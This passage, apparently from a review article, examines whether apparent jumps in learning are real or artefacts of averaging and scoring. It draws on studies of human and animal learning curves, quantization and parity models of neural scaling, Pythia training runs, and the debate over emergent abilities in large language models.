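Lewandowsky warns that smooth curves often explain apparently stepped data just as well or better, and that telling the difference takes a very large number of observations. Donner and Hardy checked for this problem by fitting artificial records. A common statistical criterion for choosing the number of pieces wrongly split about half of the smooth records. They added a stricter test, which lowered the error rate to 18%. They found breaks in roughly 80% of the real records, compared with the 18% or so expected if everyone had learned smoothly and the artificial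 noise was realistic.

The breaks are therefore probably real for many people, but most of the improvement was gradual. After allowing for measurement noise, one smooth curve per person explained 86% of the variation in scores, and splitting the curves into pieces raised this to 91%.

### Sudden and gradual learning with the same average

Whether learning is sudden can depend on what there is to learn. Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, gave 44 people two tasks. In both, people saw two pictures of butterflies or human-like figures and tried to choose the one that earned money. A rule combining two features identified the right picture in one task, but the other had no such rule, so people had to memorise the pictures. The researchers told participants whether to look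 for a rule or memorise, but not what the rule was.

The average curves for the two tasks were nearly identical, and people took about equally long to solve them. But they typically went from guessing to 80% correct in about 5 trials in the task with a rule, compared with about 28 in the memorising task. This is the same difficulty as with the two sets of 100 benchmark tasks in the previous section, but in real data.

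Group curves can also mix learners with people who never learn. Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, analysed two memory experiments with about 300 people each. In one, people saw arrays of six coloured squares, and one array returned 30 times while the others appeared only once. In the other, they recalled lists of nine consonants, one of which returned 20 times. In both experiments, average recall of the repeated material rose gradually. But a model that estimated each person's starting point and speed separately showed that some people never improved, while the others improved after a delay and then faster than the group curve suggested. Those who improved generally started to do so only when or after they noticed the repetition.

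Other individual records contain both sudden and gradual change. Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, studied 134 mice learning to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. The mice averaged about 14,800 choices each. The researchers' model allowed new behaviours to appear suddenly and existing ones to drift slowly, and describing the learning required both. One mouse went through eight distinct behaviours. Its progress included abrupt setbacks, such as a strongly biased behaviour that appeared for a few dozen trials after the mouse had already learned to do well.

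Pooling trials can make even a single learner's progress look more gradual than it was. The monkeys in *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) typically went from a mix of right and wrong responses to near-perfect performance in almost a single step. Calculating accuracy over fixed blocks of trials would have made that change look less sudden.

### Aligning records on the moment of change

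Lining up learners' records before averaging them can keep individual changes visible. Hayes proposed the backward learning curve to do this. Researchers choose a criterion, such as 83% correct, find the block of trials where each learner begins to meet it consistently, and number that block zero. They then average everyone's results one block before, two blocks before and so on. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each improved suddenly at a different time. The ordinary average rose gradually, but the backward curve had a sharp jump.

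In two real experiments, people sorted patterns into categories by a rule they had to discover. On the backward curves, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 96%, and nearly all of the gain came between two successive blocks of six trials.

The method itself can produce part of such a jump. The score on a block just before the criterion must be below 83%, or the block would count as part of the successful run, and the score on a block just after it must be at least 83%. Smith and Ell therefore simulated learners with 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the change. Only learners whose true accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points or more gave results like the human ones. Every simulated learner changed suddenly, so this check tests the size of the change but not its speed. However, they also tested established models that learn through small adjustments, and these could not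 reproduce the human jumps.

The same method works for AI benchmarks with repeated runs. Researchers estimate each task's threshold, shift the task's curve to put the threshold at zero, and average the curves. In the earlier example with 100 evenly spread thresholds, this would narrow the average's transition width from about 8 units of ability to 0.44, the same as for a single task. If every task had the same gradual curve, shifting the curves would not narrow the transition.

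Noise can produce false steps here too. Suppose several models each have a 50% chance of passing each task, and each model tries each task once. If researchers line up the tasks at a point where one model fails and the next succeeds, the average will jump from 0% to 100% there, although the models don't differ. New runs by the same models would average 50% on both sides. It is safer to locate the change with one set of runs and calculate the average from another, and to put artificial gradual data through the same procedure, as Harris did.

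### How far the comparison goes

Animals in an experiment learn separately, so one rat working out that a light means food doesn't help the others learn it, and their jumps are unlikely to bunch together. But many tasks given to one AI model can depend on the same skill, as the exam questions depended on the answer format, so jumps on those tasks can bunch together. The jumps in the memory experiments would probably bunch together too if the researchers told everyone which list was going to return.

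The learners in a group are more like repeated training runs of one model with different random starting values, such as the runs in which Zhao and colleagues taught small models to add. Successive released models also differ from an animal's record because each is a new learner rather than the same one at a later date. Copies of a single model saved at intervals during its training are more like an animal's record.

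## Training experiments: skills learned one at a time

Researchers who train their own models can test copies saved throughout a run. They can also choose what there is to learn and how often each part appears in the training data. Several groups have used this control to test whether loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of separate skills, each learned suddenly.

### From separate skills to a power law

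Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this explanation into a formula. They assume that a model has to learn separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. At any time, the model either has a skill or lacks it. It acquires the skills in order of usefulness, starting with the one that the most predictions depend on. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that depend on the k-th skill is

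p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 0.4, the second skill comes up about 38% as often as the first, and the hundredth about 0.16% as often.

Suppose that each prediction depends on just one skill, and that its loss is b before the model has learned the skill and a afterwards. With the first n skills, the model has an average loss of

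L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

When n is large, an integral from n to infinity is a good approximation to the sum:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ (1/ζ(α+1)) ∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

The excess loss, L_n − a, therefore falls as a power law, n^(−α). With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills cuts the excess loss by 60%. The result barely changes if missing rare skills add more loss than missing common ones, because this adds only a slowly varying logarithmic term.

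The steps are hard to see because each new skill removes a smaller fraction of the remaining excess loss than the one before. From the same formulas, dividing the next skill's share by the remaining sum gives a fraction of about α/n. With α = 0.4, the first skill removes about a third of the excess loss, while after 100 skills the next one removes only 0.4% of what remains.

Michaud and colleagues then link n to quantities that a developer can change. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, a training set of D examples is enough to learn every skill k for which D·p_k is at least τ. The number of such skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the number of steps needed to learn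 a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

This links two exponents that researchers usually measure separately. If loss scales with model size to the power −0.4, it should scale with data to the power −0.29. Michaud and colleagues compared this relationship with published measurements but found them too messy to support or contradict it.

### Five hundred parity problems

A direct test required data in which the skills were known, so the experiment used parity problems. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. A small network received 100 random bits and had to output the parity of three of them, whose positions it was not given. There were 500 versions of this problem, each with its own three positions, and 500 extra input bits indicated the version. The frequency of the k-th version was proportional to k^(−1.4), which makes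 α equal to 0.4.

Michaud and colleagues varied the network's single hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. During training, the loss on each version stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, usually earlier for the common versions than for the rare ones. Because the drops came at different times, the mean loss fell steadily and roughly followed a power law in model size, amount of data and number of training steps.

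The exponents did not all match the theory. For training steps, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues point out that rare versions took less extra time to learn than they had assumed, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. By the same derivation, this would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap is probably because there were only 500 versions. Once a network has learned the 100 most common ones, the other 400 leave less than half the excess loss that an endless list would, so the loss falls faster than the formula predicts.

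Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the on-off skills with a simple model whose learning they could calculate exactly. Its strength on each skill is the product of two parameters, and growth in either speeds up growth in the other, so the strength follows a logistic curve, with training time in place of ability. They fitted one number to a network learning a single parity problem, and the resulting curves closely matched how another network learned five of them.

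In this model, both the midpoint of a skill's curve and its width are inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. A skill that comes up a hundredth as often takes a hundred times as many steps to begin improving noticeably, and its climb then takes a hundred times as many steps too. If a skill's strength starts at a thousandth of its final value, it goes from 10% to 90% of that value while the training time roughly doubles. This looks abrupt on the logarithmic axes that researchers normally use for scaling laws, but much more gradual on a linear axis of training steps.

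### Tasks that share a skill

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) used a larger version of the parity test to measure how much averaging across tasks stretches out the fall in loss. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 64 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of two particular bits out of 64. The most common task came up 64 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, while the average loss, weighted by task frequency, took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

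More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs with new random starts or newly shuffled frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, and in three of those runs one or two tasks remained unlearned. Frequency predicts the order fairly well, but chance also affects it, and some tasks are easier than others of the same type.

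Minniti and colleagues also built 32 tasks, each with two parts. One part was a single bit that no other task used. The other was the parity of three bits, which the task shared with seven other tasks. The answer was the NAND of the two parts, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise.

A network that has learned neither part can reach an average loss of 0.81 bits at best, since the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. For comparison, a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. If the network has learned one part, the answer must be 1 when that part is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that part is 1. These two cases are equally common, so the lowest average loss is 0.5 bits. A network that has learned both parts can reach zero.

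Minniti and colleagues describe one of the 32 tasks in detail. The network had learned its private bit by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. The task therefore improved in two sudden jumps. This is one task in one run, and a loss at the predicted level does not prove that the network calculates the two parts separately. Still, it shows how a prediction that draws on many skills could improve in so many small jumps that its curve looks gradual. It also suggests how jumps could bunch together, because learning one shared parity should complete eight tasks at around the same time.

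In another experiment, some tasks required only a parity, and others required a result that built on one of those parities. When the combined tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 comparisons over three random starts. When they came up five times as often, it learned the combined task first in 73 of the 96, apparently by finding a direct solution instead of combining two parts it had already learned. The tasks were the same in both cases, so any fixed list of skills faces the difficulty that both the order of learning and what counts as a single skill can depend on the training data.

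### Where a power law could come from

Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, and Minniti and colleagues offer a reason. Specialised skills build on general ones, so there are more of them, and each comes up less often. Suppose each level of specialisation has twice as many skills as the one before, and each skill comes up 1/2.3 times as often. After ten levels, there are about 1,000 times as many skills per level, and each is about 4,000 times rarer. Frequency then falls as rank to the power −1.2, which corresponds to α = 0.2. The result depends on how quickly frequencies fall compared with the growth in the number of skills, and they don't have to fall by a constant factor at each level.

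They built parity tasks with this structure for three values of α and trained networks of ten different widths. To test the effect of data, they followed one long training run for each α and fitted a straight line to the middle part of each curve on logarithmic axes. They also fitted each half of that part separately.

| | α = 0.20 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size exponent, predicted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
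| Size exponent, fitted | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Data exponent, predicted | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Data exponent, fitted | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Data exponent, earlier half | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Data exponent, later half | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The size exponents agree well with the theory. The data exponents look reasonable for the whole curve, but not when its two halves are compared. For α = 0.34, the curve is more than three times as steep in the earlier half as in the later one, so the fitted 0.29 is an average of two quite different slopes. A straight line can fit a loss curve closely even when the exponent isn't stable.

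### Why parity is a favourable case

The parity experiments show that many sudden improvements can produce a smooth power law in a real neural network. We can't conclude from them that loss falls this way in language models, because the researchers built most of the required structure into the data. They made the skills separate, chose power-law frequencies for them, and included in each input a label for the skill it needed. A language model has to infer the skill from the text.

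Parity is also an unusually all-or-nothing problem. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still has a 50% chance of being right, the same as if it had found none. Much of what people know about language is useful even when it is incomplete. Someone with only a rough idea of what a word means can still guess what comes after it better than someone who has never seen it.

Minniti and colleagues studied a task closer to ordinary language. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to write numbers in English words. The training data covered 300 numbers, such as 346. They measured how much each stage of training helped or harmed each prediction, then tried to describe the results with a few on-off skills, which the model either has or lacks. Thirteen such skills accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation, depending on the layer. Using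 thirteen components that could have graded and negative effects instead accounted for 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that training had made some predictions worse for a time. So even for a task with a few clear rules, on-off skills left much of the variation unexplained.

The quantization model also assumes that skills are independent of each other, which is one of the criticisms in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that depend on a shared structure. They invented a language with a grammar and rules about which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not, and trained transformers to do several small tasks with its sentences. Performance on those tasks began to rise suddenly once a model had learned the grammar and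 the word rules. If natural language has many structures that several tasks depend on, jumps will bunch together more than they do with independent parity problems.

### Single predictions in language models

To see whether language models learn in the same way, Michaud and colleagues tested seven of the Pythia models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that convert between text and numbers). They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model predicts one at a time. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit this trend, so they left it out of the estimate.

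Token losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the rest were spread over a wide range. The losses would have formed two groups if each token depended on one skill and all tokens had the same loss before their skill was learned and the same lower loss afterward. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model had given them probabilities between about 1/30 and 1/1,000.

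Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. More often, it fell at several sizes. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic, because one skill could explain the drop, and the second kind polygenic, because it would take several.

The polygenic tokens make the model much harder to test, though they don't refute it, since the two-part parity tasks also improved in several steps. Enough small skills can add up to any smooth curve, so gradual improvement fits the model as well as sudden improvement does. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and write that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden steps.

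The abrupt examples are not conclusive either. Each size of model was trained only once, and among millions of tokens some will show a large drop between two models by chance. Picking out those tokens afterwards carries the same risk as lining up the rats' records on their sharpest rise. With several runs of each size, researchers could check whether the drop always came between the same two sizes.

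A different test is to look for the skills and count how often each comes up. The gradient for a given token shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on similar parts of the model. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

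On logarithmic axes, the sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, because the slope should be −(α+1) and α should equal the scaling exponent of 0.083. The estimated uncertainty in the slope is 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But that uncertainty is more than twice the predicted α. If α were 0.24, as the measured slope implies, making a model ten times larger would cut the excess loss by 42% instead of 17%. The same method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on parity data where the known slope was −1.4. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that language has the distribution of skills the theory predicts.

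The quantization model is still a popular way to derive scaling laws. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of calculation should also improve faster on ordinary text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to training on a limited amount of text. Rereading the same text adds no examples of skills that are missing from it, so a larger model helps less when there is little new text. Neither paper offers a new test of whether skills are separate.

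### Changes that the loss on a token conceals

If predicting a token draws on several skills, the token's loss is a kind of average over them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate this average into its parts. A training step changes all of a model's parameters together, but it can be treated as a combination of movements in separate directions, just as walking north-east combines walking north and walking east. For a small step, the change in a token's loss is roughly the sum, over all directions, of the slope of the loss in each direction multiplied by the distance moved in that direction.

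They chose directions in which the loss curved strongly and added a correction for that curvature. For each token, they kept a running total of how much movement in each direction had changed that token's loss. Then they grouped tokens whose totals changed similarly over time.

They first tried this on a small transformer with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. They knew it would have to learn to carry a 1, the step that GPT-3 often got wrong. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves separated positions, such as hundreds and tens, but did not isolate carrying. At most about half of the digits in any group involved a carry. After they split the loss by direction, they found a group in which 97% did. The model had been learning something about carrying that the ordinary loss curves did not show.

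They call a change a hidden breakthrough if it happens after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. 35.5% of the groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they date each breakthrough from the point where the curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. So the main change came late in 35.5% of the groups, but not necessarily suddenly. The evidence for suddenness comes from the shapes of the curves.

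In a second experiment, they trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. Along one direction, the loss changed abruptly for a group containing the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another, the loss on one type of noun phrase fell while the loss on a similar-looking type rose, which would be unexpected if skills simply add up.

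For these groups of Wikipedia tokens, the ordinary loss stayed smooth while its components jumped. This differs from a jump in pass rate, because a person who tested the model on "to" and "from" throughout training would have seen gradual improvement. The result supports the idea that gradual improvement on one prediction can consist of several faster changes, but only in small models, and only if the chosen directions correspond to skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that one direction could mix several concepts and consider the best choice of directions an open question.

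### Identical models with different random starts

Most of these experiments followed one or a few training runs, so they give little evidence on whether a jump always comes at the same point. On the 40-digit additions, some runs succeeded and others of the same size failed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language task. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. The correct rule in English is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can bark will run" becomes "will the dog that can bark run?" The other rule is to move the first auxiliary, which gives "can the dog that bark will run?" They then tested the models on sentences where the rules gave different answers, so a model would score 100% if it followed the English rule and zero if it followed the other.

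They trained 80 copies in each setting, each from a different random start. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. But the random start made little difference to general performance. In Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiments, the distribution of training loss across 80 starts had a single smooth peak, even where scores on the tested skill fell into separate groups.

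An average over starts can even fall while the successful models improve. In another experiment, they trained models to count from one number to another and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. As they made the models wider, the average accuracy first fell and then rose again. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded. Suppose that 60% of runs succeed at one size with 80% accuracy, 40% succeed at the next size with 90% accuracy, and the rest score zero. The average then falls from 48% to 36%.

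Averaging over starts also doesn't always smooth out a jump. In the question task, Zhao and colleagues also varied the other sentences in the training data, some of which favoured the English rule. When the share of those sentences reached 10%, the average over 80 starts rose steeply, from close to zero to about 80%, as most of the copies switched from one rule to the other. As with tasks that depend on the same skill, the average jumps when the changes happen close together.

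### Random timing in the Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size and 154 copies saved during training from each start. They gave the models short tests, such as copying a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the text, and recorded when the correct token became a model's top prediction.

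On the copying test, some smaller models succeeded while others of the same size never did. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded. Larger models tended to succeed earlier, but the timing varied between starts even at the same size. A harder test was to work out which of two people in a sentence would receive something. Most models with around 124 million parameters could not do this by the end of training.

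Within one run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000 in total, so most of the rise took less than 1% of training. It could still have been gradual within those 1,000 steps. This is evidence that single predictions in a language model can switch quite sharply. An average over the ten starts would rise much more gradually, because the switches came at different times.

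Baherwani and colleagues traced the timing of the jump to the attention heads. When a transformer predicts a token, each attention head gives a weight to each earlier token. To copy a sequence, the model needs one head to find where the same tokens appeared before, and other heads to support it. In the last saved version of the model before the jump, many of the weights were still spread almost evenly across the earlier tokens.

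The researchers took the weights of up to 16 attention heads from the first copy that passed the test and inserted them into the previous copy, which had failed. This recovered most of the improvement without further training. The earlier copy could already do most of the other calculations it needed, but its attention heads were focusing on the wrong parts of the input. This is stronger evidence than a jump in a curve, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the expected result.

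They then studied how a network finds the relevant inputs, using an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. The network learned the output bits one at a time, with long flat stretches in between, and the order varied with the random start. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the relevant bits, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. So most of the delay came from finding the three bits, not from learning to calculate their parity.

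Longer inputs make this search harder. In another artificial task, the network had to predict a row of coloured cells, each of which depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same push to its attention heads, it began to improve after about 100 steps, and the delay no longer grew with the length of the row. Adding more attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right pattern early. That would explain why larger models tend to jump sooner, and why the timing still depends partly on chance.

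Baherwani and colleagues also found variation within a single skill. Models learned to solve different copying examples at different steps of the same training run. In the largest models, the important heads for two examples overlapped by about 23%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the examples relied partly on the same mechanism. They think a model may learn how to copy before it learns to recognise all the situations in which it should. An average over many copying examples would then rise more slowly than the result on any one of them. These were simple skills in models with less than a billion parameters, and it is not known whether harder tasks in much larger models depend on a similar search.

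## Does the jump lie in the model or in the scoring?

A model usually gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right. Its score could therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise suddenly, even if the model improves steadily. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the reported jumps come from this kind of scoring.

### Steady and sudden gains on BIG-bench

Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine, 450 researchers put together its 204 tasks. Each task is a set of questions on one theme, such as unscrambling words, so its score is already an aggregate. Scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero until models reached a certain size and then jumped.

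The project had a formula for each pattern, which Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. Suppose that I is the difference between the best and worst scores in a model family, with a minus sign if the worst score came from the larger model, and that z is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of z²)

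breakthroughness = I / √(median of z²)

If six models score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 5. If they score 1%, 2%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 51%, the overall gain is the same, but linearity falls to 2.3 and breakthroughness rises to 50. The one big step raises the mean of the squared steps but does not affect their median.

Breakthroughness is a fragile measure. If the weak models' scores had varied by two points instead of one, breakthroughness would have been about 25. It also depends on the gaps between models, because a few more models between the last two might have split the big step into several small ones. Xia and colleagues found that the two formulas weren't enough to identify the patterns, so they also checked the curves by eye.

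### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of jumps from several model families. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed close to chance up to a certain model size and then rose well above chance.

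Researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench task sets by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model did better than guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size. The researchers found no clear pattern in which subjects showed jumps, and arithmetic had a fairly low share of them.

A longer list by Wei, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, adds 51 subjects from the MMLU exam. For 44 of them, the first model to succeed was the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. The next smaller Chinchilla had only 7 billion parameters, so the scores can't show how quickly performance improved between those two sizes.

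Wei and colleagues had already noted that demanding an exact match could hide gradual progress on long answers. On six emergent task sets, the loss of Google's LaMDA models on the correct answers fell even at model sizes where scores were still close to chance. But Wei and colleagues thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, and some remained when they gave partial credit.

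### How steady progress could produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the scoring the main explanation. They start from a model family whose loss per token falls smoothly with size. The probability p of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer needs L correct tokens, and mistakes are independent of each other, then

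whole-answer accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by 19 percentage points, while the share of correct answers grows about seventyfold. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

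Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent. If a model always got either all 20 tokens right or all 20 wrong, 90% accuracy per token would mean 90% of answers were correct, instead of 12%. Their formula is therefore an approximation, and it can exaggerate the effect of strict scoring.

A test with few questions can make the jump look sharper still. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 2,000 questions, that chance is 14%.

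The formula also limits how much strict scoring can explain. The loss per token must fall by a factor of about 22 for whole-answer accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is. Longer answers need a lower loss per token to reach the same accuracy, so their accuracy rises at a larger model size. But the rise is sudden only if the loss on the answer's tokens falls quickly as models grow.

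GPT-3 got 8% of three-digit additions right at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits, all equally likely to be right, those scores correspond to about 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit rises much less sharply, but the loss per digit still falls by a factor of about 11. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an example, the average loss on ordinary text would fall by only 12% over the same range. By this rough estimate, the scoring accounts for part of the jump, but the model also improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

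### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required exact answers, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

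With more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies. This is good evidence because the results could easily have contradicted the formula. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker. It comes from only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a sudden change in that range.

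They also examined the jumps that Wei had labelled in BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under two of 39 scoring methods, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives a 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and a 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used each method, because the most common methods would account for most of the jumps anyway.

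Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly by re-scoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score. With two options, this is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the correct one. If that probability rises from 45% to 55%, the right-or-wrong grade jumps from 0 to 1, but the Brier score only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

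The average score on a task set jumps only if the correct option overtakes the others on many questions at around the same model size, so a step on one question does not explain it. Strict grading makes the jump possible, but something about the models or the questions must also make the correct option take the lead at similar sizes across questions.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that work with images. In networks that compressed and rebuilt pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild them seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified images showed a jump when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

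Chance may have created some of the other apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 BIG-bench task sets, about 40 scoring methods for each and about 10 model families. A few of those roughly 88,000 combinations could look like breakthroughs by luck. They claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities seem to come from how researchers analysed the results, and they don't rule out that language models can have such abilities.

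### When only the whole answer is useful

One reply is that people often need the whole answer. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. For similar reasons, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible way to score word unscrambling. Edit distance can also be a poor guide to how bad a mistake is. If the right sum is 4,872, both 4,871 and 9,872 have one wrong digit, but the second is much further off.

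Other answers are still useful with a few mistakes. If one word in twenty of a translated letter is odd, a reader may still understand it. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study on whether human judgements of quality also change sharply.

This reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't show whether the model itself changed suddenly. In the example with 20 tokens, a model can go from useless to useful over a short stretch of progress without any sudden change in how it produces each token.

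### Jumps in continuous measures

Another reply is that some jumps remain when the measure is continuous. Wei and colleagues' partial-credit scores are not very strong evidence for this, because a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate small differences. Their scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, the versions used in BIG-bench fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

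Better evidence comes from MMLU. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) scored models on it with the Brier score, a continuous measure, and still found a sharp improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities start to improve only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous measures.

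Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had caused the split between successes and failures in their addition models. They rescored each answer by its highest loss on any one token, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and the training runs still fell into two groups. The MMLU runs also formed two groups when measured by loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of those losses. The scoring therefore did not create the groups, but this evidence concerns differences between runs of the same size rather than a jump from one size to the next.

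A smooth measure can also miss the ability in question. On three multiple-choice task sets, Wei and colleagues found that larger LaMDA models gave higher probabilities to both the correct and the incorrect answers. They attributed this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose substantially only at the size where the two probabilities diverged. Below that size, the falling loss on correct answers was a real improvement, but it didn't help the models distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

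Xia and colleagues found something similar in Meta's OPT models. On task sets where accuracy rose suddenly, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at about the same point. A continuous measure for multiple-choice questions should therefore compare the options with each other. A smooth curve for the correct option alone is weak evidence that the jump came from scoring.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's mechanisms. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that continuous measures smooth out only some jumps.

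### Smooth only in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. Finding a smooth measure addresses the sharpness, but it doesn't necessarily show that the ability was predictable. With dozens of measures to choose from, researchers can often find one that looks smooth after they see the results.

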